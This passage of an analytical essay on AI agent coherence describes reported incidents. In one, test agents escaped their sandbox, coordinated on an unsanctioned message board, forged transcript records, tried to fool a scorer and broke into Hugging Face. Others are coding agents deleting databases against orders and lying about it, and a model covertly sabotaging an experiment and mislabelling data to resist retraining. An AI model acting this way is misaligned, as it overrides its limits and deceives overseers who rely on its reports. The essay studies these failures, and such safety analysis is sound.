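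The first objection is right about the terminology, and the researchers largely conceded this. A reply beneath the critique suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. It adds that the paper did not study two other relevant kinds of coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The team has since adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe its link with task length as their most robust finding.

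It matters a great deal whether the errors within a run fit together. An agent could adopt a different harmful goal on each run and pursue it skilfully until the run ends. Its behaviour would vary widely between runs, but within each run it would plan coherently. Measuring variance between runs can't rule out such an agent, though it might be hard to build one that forgets its goal between runs but never during one.

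The median split doesn't fully settle the role of difficulty either. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can reach almost any answer. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Runs in the software experiments also had a limit of 250 messages and one hour, and a run that hit it counted as leaving every test result unchanged. If some attempts at a long task finish and others hit the limit, the results will vary for that reason alone.

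If these explanations are right, the link has a different cause but still exists, so someone supervising an agent has reason to check an unusually long attempt more carefully. But anyone predicting how future models will fail needs to know the cause.

The variance also includes failures of attention and information-seeking as well as failures of values. Researchers could separate these fairly easily by repeating the agent's instructions just before the decision and giving it an explicit way to request information. Failures that persisted after both changes would be more likely to involve values. Forgetting should get worse as a task gets longer, but there is no obvious reason why badly calibrated values would. If forgetting explains most of the trend, better memory might reverse it without improving the agent's goals.

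The critique also claims that the paper assumes away AIs that deliberately deceive their developers. The researchers replied that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not intend. That is true once the AI acts on its plan. But while it behaves well to pass its tests, it adds nothing to the measured bias, so a low bias on ordinary test questions is weak evidence that no such plan exists.

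### Signs of growing consistency

Some research finds that larger models are more coherent in a sense closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and looked for utilities that would explain the answers. The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences, like those of the pizza customer, became rare in the largest models, and their choices between lotteries came closer to the expected-utility formula.

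This is evidence against a general drift towards incoherence, but the form of the questions limits it. A model that must choose one of two outcomes has little opportunity to reveal a preferential gap. It could choose consistently between the egg and the album even if its preferences don't rank them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how survey questions are presented can shift the preferences models express. A model that is consistent within one format may therefore be inconsistent across formats.

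Choosing between descriptions is also easier than acting. A model might always choose the description of a working program over that of a broken one and still break a program on the fortieth step of a repair.

AI companies are working hard on that weakness. The critique points out that they are trying to build systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods, which is much of what people mean by a coherent agent. Longer tasks require fewer errors per step. An agent that completes a 100-step task half the time, and fails if any step fails, must succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time. To do equally well on a 200-step task, it needs about 99.65%, or half as many errors per step. But its remaining errors can be as scattered as before, so an agent can complete longer tasks even as its error-incoherence rises.

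### Coherence and the value of trying again

Another commenter on the critique distinguishes "absolute coherence", the ability to organise many actions towards a task, from "relative coherence", how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. The commenter thinks Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more today.

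Models' absolute coherence is clearly growing, since they can complete longer tasks, but it's much less clear whether their relative coherence is growing too. Their stated preferences have become more consistent in at least one format. However, their errors vary more on longer tasks, and on the hardest questions larger models' errors aren't reliably more consistent. Most of this evidence comes from models that are more than a year old, and it neither shows that capable models converge on one stable set of goals nor rules it out.

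The same comment lists relentlessness as a separate property, which none of these studies measured. The survey had no question about it. Hägele and colleagues scored every attempt separately, so their results don't show whether a model would have tried again after failing. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, which doesn't require persistence.

Error-incoherence does, however, affect how much an agent gains by persisting. Suppose two models each solve 20% of a set of tasks on the first attempt, and each task has a single test. One model always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero. The other has a 20% chance on every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.2. After 20 independent attempts at each task, the first model has solved 20% of the tasks and the second about 99%. The two are equally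 unreliable for a user who needs the right answer the first time, but the less consistent model is far more capable if a checker recognises success and failures don't end the search.

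## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

None of the studies of coherence measured whether an agent keeps trying after it fails. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 left a large, messy record of agents that kept trying. Over several days, agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a report. The reports describe both error-filled search and organised pursuit of a goal, often by the same agents.

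### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program with such a flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, called the flag, and submit it as proof.

Some of the flaws can't be used in this way, although the test's creators didn't intend to set impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the creators' estimate that this affects 30–40% of the target programs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

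OpenAI began a large batch of these tests on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal store. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on its task worked out how to leave notes in the store and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

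The agents also found flaws in the store that let them reach the internet. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed publicly and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

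About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in only on July 20.

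### Stuck agents kept searching

The best evidence that tenacity mattered comes from the tasks that the agents discussed. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

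(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent has no reason to keep searching once it solves its task, so an impossible task can keep it searching until its budget runs out, as these agents had learned to do in training. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview by Patel, Cotra describes them as trying "all sorts of different ways" to cheat. Many of their ideas involved getting information or software from outside, which led them to the internal store and from there to the board.

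OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the board. It had given some of them far larger budgets than its products allow. One explanation is that agents became more reckless as their failures accumulated. This fits OpenAI's report that they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time.

But the pattern doesn't require any change in the agents. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of stumbling on the board in each hour of work. It then has about a 5% chance of finding it within five hours and a 63% chance within a hundred. Participation would rise simply because the agents kept searching.

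Training had also rewarded agents for searching beyond the limits of a task. In one example from OpenAI's report, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the page had no setting for this. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. It received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. (Whether such training produces a general drive for reward is a separate question for risk arguments.)

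The 1,200 agents on the board were a minority of those OpenAI launched, no more than 6% if it launched at least 20,000. But agents on the board were very likely to take part in what the others there were doing. Of 533 agents active there when the attack took off, more than 90% joined it.

### A campaign based on a mistake

Within about an hour of the board's first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target program. Within four hours, another agent had confirmed that the method worked. The agents could have submitted flags calculated this way and received full marks.

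The agents held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their runs and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the result a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how the test worked and got it wrong. They worked for days more without improving their scores.

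The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn about this scorer. The agents hoped to find records of other runs, or some of the scoring software, that would show them how to fool it. Better-informed agents would probably have submitted the calculated flags and stopped. That would still have been cheating, but a break-in at Hugging Face would have been much less likely. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, incoherence reduces effective capability. These agents did waste most of their effort, as measured by their own aim, but that wasted effort caused the damage.

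Being wrong doesn't make the agents incoherent, though. The paper does describe the check, so a careful planner that read it could have reached the same conclusion. Hundreds of agents also made the same mistake, so the statistical measure that Hägele and colleagues use would count it as bias, not variance.

The mistake lasted because the agents had no way to test it. An agent's run ended when it submitted its flag, so the agent never learned its score. The intrusion gave much better feedback, because a server either returned the data or didn't. In fuzzing terms, the agents had a good checker for each step of the break-in but none for whether the break-in was worth doing, which may explain how they could carry out the steps so competently while being so confused about the purpose.

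Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
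| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and were broadly hoping to find something interesting. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that other agents' logs might contain "novel exploration" even if all those agents had failed. Another hoped that Hugging Face's systems might supply the target programs for the test, which would let the agents swap in easier ones. The agents it sent to look found no sign of this, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell whether there was ever a good reason to expect it.

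### Errors along the way

The agents also made many smaller, more scattered mistakes. They duplicated one another's work, and one of the main coordinators complained about it. OpenAI quotes another agent's complaint that a different group's traffic was blocking its own and that the group had ignored its requests to pause.

Some of the agents' machines occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state. The agents wanted to predict these resets because they hoped a reset would load an altered target program. They first blamed memory shortages, until several agents reported resets without a shortage. Later, one agent decided from very little evidence that the resets were periodic and told others to prepare for the next one, which didn't come when predicted. Another persuaded agents to rush their plans before a wave of resets, which came much later than it had forecast. One agent tried to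 cause a reset and seems to have permanently crashed its own run.

On July 13, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names and posted as someone else. The post set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then sensibly began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents were inconsistent in how they tried to conceal their actions. Many expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to tamper with the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found false records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, though the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. But the agents didn't alter their written reasoning, which described the tampering openly, so any scorer that read the whole transcript would have found the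 plan. The investigators aren't sure why the agents ignored this risk.

The agents' goals could also change quickly. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

### Signs of a shared purpose

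The agents were also far better organised than a crowd of independent searchers. About ten hours after one agent founded the board, another arrived with the same task but a much larger budget. The founder sent over its notes so that the newcomer could continue the research. The newcomer then became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

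It directed agents to three main projects: replacing the target programs with versions they could solve, tampering with records, and interfering with the scoring. Each project involved dozens or hundreds of agents, and all three were attempts to pass the test.

Learning about the scorer was one part of this work that an agent could not have done alone. An agent had to leave behind software that would send a report to the board after the agent submitted its answer. By then the agent's own run would be over, so only others could benefit. The first reports, on July 9, showed little more than that something had read the answer. Many later attempts failed. On July 11, after a dozen or more agents had offered files or suggestions, one report included the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

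The board worked like the shared pool of inputs in coverage-guided fuzzing, but it stored mistakes as well as partial successes. Newcomers started from the belief in a strict scorer that they got from the founder's notes. The simple formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, doesn't fit the incident because the attempts were not independent.

The agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Cotra told Patel that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes. But an agent could also follow the rules without giving others a real chance to object. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan,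 received none and went ahead.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. A coordinator approved one experiment on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath", the permanent loss of its target program. This is weaker evidence of loyalty to a group than it looks, because many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen a calculated flag, and they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and fail them whatever they did next. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero. The agent that had invented the scorer reports also backed out of a riskier version when it estimated the risk to its own submission at more than 10%.

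These agents had not forgotten their own tasks, but they also gave a lot of help that brought them no benefit. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed requests from the board. If so, their cooperation could have been a habit from training that involved no lasting commitment to the group.

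### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI defined the period they could examine. That period ended on July 13 and excluded the training in which agents had first used message boards. It also excluded an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in May on RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Willison (2026) describes this attack as undisclosed.

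OpenAI first supplied transcripts chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. It later added transcripts from agents that had mentioned the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly sampled board messages to an agent in this collection, so its coverage of the board is very good. But the collection can't show what other agents did. Some with impossible tasks may have given up or reported the problem. Without knowing how many did, nobody can calculate how often an impossible task leads an agent to misbehave.

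The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the attackers seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. This is a reason to discount the evidence that the attackers acted coherently somewhat more than the evidence that they made errors.

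OpenAI also removed some technical details and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt, though Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw.

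OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false records in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the discrepancy matters to anyone relying on such records to work out what an agent did.

### Search, collective or broken safeguards

The incident looks much like a persistent search. Many agents tried many things, most of which failed, and the board preserved the few that worked. One agent found both the credentials for Hugging Face and the first way into its data, and hundreds of others then copied or extended that agent's work. The attack needed no single plan covering all of this, and OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

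Describing the incident as a search leaves out how much of the work was deliberate. Cotra described to Patel a collective that ran large research projects, in which agents built on one another's results and took risks for the sake of the whole. This explains the coordinators, the handovers and the reports from agents whose runs were over. Some of the collective's work also outlasted the agents that did it. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal store.

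But the collective's shared purpose was fairly thin. The agents were nearly all copies of one model, taking the same test and stuck for the same reason, so they could share an aim without agreeing on one. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what others on the board were doing. Others drifted away from the aim, including one that noted in its reasoning that the group had "diverged" from the original task. The agents showed little sign of any goal beyond passing the test and gaining abilities that might help with it. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people.

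In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar thinks that discussing the agents' motives distracts from more basic failures in the systems around them. He argues that an agent should never be able to alter the record of its own actions, that ordinary network monitoring should have caught the traffic leaving the test environment, and that OpenAI had deliberately made the set-up permissive. He would rather read something like an air-crash report than an account of agents that "sacrificed themselves".

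Others raised similar points early on. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, quotes Martin Alderson's observation that Hugging Face has an "enormous attack surface" because so many of its services run untrusted models and code. Willison himself was puzzled that OpenAI hadn't noticed what was happening.

OpenAI had received a warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and linked it to an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The failure was in how they responded to the alarm. Better engineering might not have been enough to contain the agents either, since they broke out through flaws that nobody had known about.

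Haldar's argument explains well why nothing stopped the agents. For several days, the chance that a failed attempt would get an agent shut down (d in the earlier arithmetic) was close to zero, so even a wasteful search could continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But weak safeguards don't explain why the agents attacked a company unrelated to their tasks, or why so many joined in after recognising that this was out of bounds.

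The search and collective readings differ largely over where the coherence was. The test gave all the agents a similar aim, and the board kept that aim and the group's progress in view, so the campaign could continue even when individual agents were muddled, badly informed or short-lived. The incident suggests that harm on this scale doesn't require a hidden long-term goal, a correct picture of the situation or even a clear reason for the attack. It is poor evidence that such harm requires no coherence at all, because the agents still needed to follow a plan for hours and understand one another's messages. Running the same agents with and without a shared board, on equal budgets, would show how much of the result depended on coordination.

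OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards to measure what the models could do, which matters to all three readings. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on context, which supports Haldar's emphasis on the set-up. But the tests may not have covered the research model that drove the attack, since OpenAI had stopped running it by July 25.

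A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If 1,200 out of 20,000 had taken part and the reduction applied evenly, about 12 would remain. They would have far less help from one another, which might be enough to prevent a campaign like this one. But in July a single agent found the credentials and the first way in.

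## Other cases of harm by error-prone agents

In most other recorded cases of harm by AI agents, as in the Hugging Face break-in, the aim came from outside the agent, usually from a person. The agents made mistakes in all of these cases, but only some persisted, and what kept them going varied.

### A spying campaign with people in charge

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group responsible, which Anthropic says is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the important steps and decided which data to take.

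Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven. The model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

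The operators therefore checked the model's work as well as supplying the goal, and their software kept track of progress between sessions. They also misled Claude about the purpose of the work and divided the work into pieces, so no single copy needed to know the overall aim. The campaign is good evidence that an unreliable model can do serious damage as part of an organised operation, but weak evidence that it could do so alone. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group.

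According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, independent security researchers disputed that the attack's level of automation was unprecedented. If people did more of the work than Anthropic estimates, the attack relied even more on human coherence.

### Real targets mistaken for a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models got into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

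Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. They kept working on the assigned task while mistaken about where they were. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, planned to publish malicious software where other people's systems might install it. It reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. After several failed attempts, it set up the account it needed. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had not known existed.

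An unreleased research model behaved more like a fuzzer. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and got into one using basic, well-known techniques. Low-effort search works best when any victim will do, as when someone fuzzes many programs for a short time each. But this model stopped when it later worked out that the system was real.

Mistaken beliefs don't fully explain the other four runs, all by Claude Opus 4.7. In every one, the model recognised that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, but describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

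All three models were fairly coherent within a run, since they steadily pursued the test's goal. Their errors affected which systems they attacked. An equally tenacious model that understood its situation correctly and respected the limits of the exercise might have done no harm outside the test.

### Confused agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts and file storage, and could run commands.

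One researcher gave the agent Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept pressing, and Ash offered to reset the email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup. Ash was wrong about what the reset would do, but the persistence came largely from the researcher.

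In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep responding to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and began designing a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. The exchange did little harm because it used only about 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a short novel. When the researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

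Flux also mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

The agents showed little tenacity of their own. They had scheduling tools that could have let them work towards a goal without further prompting, but they rarely used these and usually asked people for detailed instructions. Faults in the tools may partly explain this. In an earlier incident, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

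These cases show that a confused agent can cause damage or runaway activity without having a hidden goal. But the researchers were trying to cause failures, so the cases are weak evidence of what the agents would have done in ordinary use.

### Deleted data and a cancelled booking

Agents have also done damage when their users weren't trying to provoke them. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite an order to freeze all changes. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

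This was one of many errors. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) describes Lemkin's complaints that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and false reports, and that it created 4,000 records of fictional people. Soon after he recovered the database, the agent violated another freeze. It kept going largely because Lemkin continued to give it work.

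The fake reports look like an attempt to hide the agent's mistake, but its claim that the lost data could not be restored made the mistake seem worse than it was. An agent trying to protect itself would have had good reason to mention that the data could be restored. Lemkin thought the agent might have invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. The agent gave panic as one reason for its actions, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused them.

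Another deletion required no persistence. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the entire live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpretation of a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting service let one command erase everything without confirmation and kept the backups in the same place as the live data.

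The PocketOS case fits Google DeepMind's argument about mistakes fairly well. The error was damaging, but it affected one company and its customers, and ordinary safety engineering could have prevented it.

The Australian booking assistant that removed a stranger from a waitlist was more persistent and made a different kind of mistake. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) quotes the assistant's message that it had "tested" cancelling other people's reservations on the person in first place. This moved its user from fourth place to third. When he asked it to undo the change, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

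In its guidance on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) calls this specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. The assistant mistakenly treated a real person's booking as something it could safely experiment on, even though it lacked the clean restart that fuzzers rely on.

### Simulations of deliberate sabotage

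It is often hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate act after a single incident. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) instead tested models repeatedly in simulated workplaces they had designed to look for harmful behaviour.

In one simulation, an agent working at an AI company had objected to an experiment on a model, and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in one run, reasoned that it should "intervene subtly". It secretly altered the experiment to have no effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked direct questions.

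Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in 1 of 20 runs. The other ten models hid none across 200 runs, though they often intervened openly.

Unlike most of the agents in the real incidents, Gemini acted against its instructions for a reason of its own, and its actions formed a coherent plan. It did not need a long series of failed attempts. But Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce this kind of failure, and refined this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of the 20 runs, the model wrote that it might be in a test. The results show that Gemini can sabotage work covertly, but they don't measure how often it would do so in real use.

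A second experiment better separates motives from mistakes. Models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers said this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said the opposite label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label only 3.3% of the time.

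Ordinary labelling errors should not depend so strongly on the consequences. Similar experiments could show whether an agent like Replit's misreports its work at random or in ways that serve some goal.

Agents can appear hostile without having a hidden goal. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents shared a codebase but had slightly different instructions, such as to convert it to different programming languages. In pursuing their assigned tasks, the agents tried to stop one another and sometimes escalated to sabotage. Anderson argues that goals tied to one context can therefore be dangerous, even if an agent has no coherent goal that persists across contexts.

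### How far the damage went

None of the real cases came near mass harm, and the simulations harmed nobody.

| Case | Level on the scale of outcomes | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Costly multi-system incident | Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts |
| Mythos 5's malicious software | Low end of the multi-system level | The software registry removed it after about an hour |
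| Anthropic's other test incidents | One breach each | The models sought only the answer to a test, and one stopped when it realised its target was real |
| Replit deletion | One breach | The recovery function worked |
| PocketOS deletion | One breach, with wider effects on customers | The company could rebuild some of its data by hand |
| Ash's email reset | One breach, very minor | The emails remained on the provider's servers |
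| Waitlist removal | One breach, very minor | The assistant removed only one person |

The espionage campaign's placement is a judgement based on the number and importance of its targets, because Anthropic did not quantify their losses.

The damage had little to do with how long the agents persisted and depended more on what they had access to. Ash and Flux talked for nine days and produced only some useless text. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds because the agent could delete the backups along with the database. Mythos 5 affected 15 systems because it published its software where strangers would run it.

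### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show that a particular way of causing harm is possible. PocketOS is probably the clearest evidence that an agent can cause a damaging accident without a coherent plan, though that agent wasn't tenacious. The more tenacious agents generally had a steady goal, at least for the length of a task. None of these cases clearly combines serious harm, long persistence and the lack of any stable goal, whether the agent's own or one supplied from outside.

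Case reports rarely show how often a route leads to harm. *Agents of Chaos* aimed to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates. Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. Six in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, but four of the six came from one scenario, in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The rate in that scenario was presumably much higher, and the average is not a reliable guide to the rate in a different scenario.

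Most attempts never appear in a case report. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 misuse report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. A coding agent that fails to delete a database because it lacks permission is unlikely to make the news. Successful intrusions can also go unreported. The two organisations Anthropic reached after its tests had not noticed the models in their systems.

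Coherent agents that hide their actions would be the hardest to notice. Suppose that these agents and error-prone agents each cause 50 harmful incidents. If people notice 40% of the incidents caused by error-prone agents and 2% of those caused by the agents that hide their actions, they will record 20 of the former and one of the latter. Anyone who relied on these records would conclude that error-prone agents caused about 95% of the incidents, when they had caused half.

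News coverage may also have the opposite bias, because a story about a lying AI attracts more attention than one about badly stored backups. Reviewing every run, as Anthropic did, avoids relying on victims or journalists noticing a problem. Such a review could still miss an agent that kept its actions and its reasons out of the transcript.

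## What capability evaluations miss when they score coherence

Unlike case reports, tests let evaluators count failures as well as successes. But most published results condense many attempts into one number, and the same models can rank differently depending on how that number is calculated. Several of the best-known scores reward consistency, so an error-prone agent gets almost no credit for the rare successes that a tenacious search depends on.

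### Every time or at least once

The simplest score is the share of tasks a model solves on one attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents as customer-service staff for a simulated airline and online shop, introduced a stricter score called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ. The more lenient pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An airline has good reason to prefer pass^k, since thousands of customers will make much the same request.

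*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If the model had had a 61% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the two kinds of score for more recent models, which made 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks.

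| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 20 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 12% |

Kimi-K3 scored highest for succeeding at least once. Claude Opus 5 scored highest for succeeding every time, at 48%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 47%, although four models beat GPT-6 Astra on single attempts. The last column is the relevant one for a company that wants an agent to issue refunds, while the middle column is more relevant to someone worried about a harm that needs only one success. The models are much closer together in the middle column.

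The estimates in the last column are slightly high. GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts. The estimate is higher because it also gives partial credit for near misses. A task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as having a 36% chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts (0.95²⁰).

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. METR normally runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. In METR's results for GPT-5, which the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

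The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

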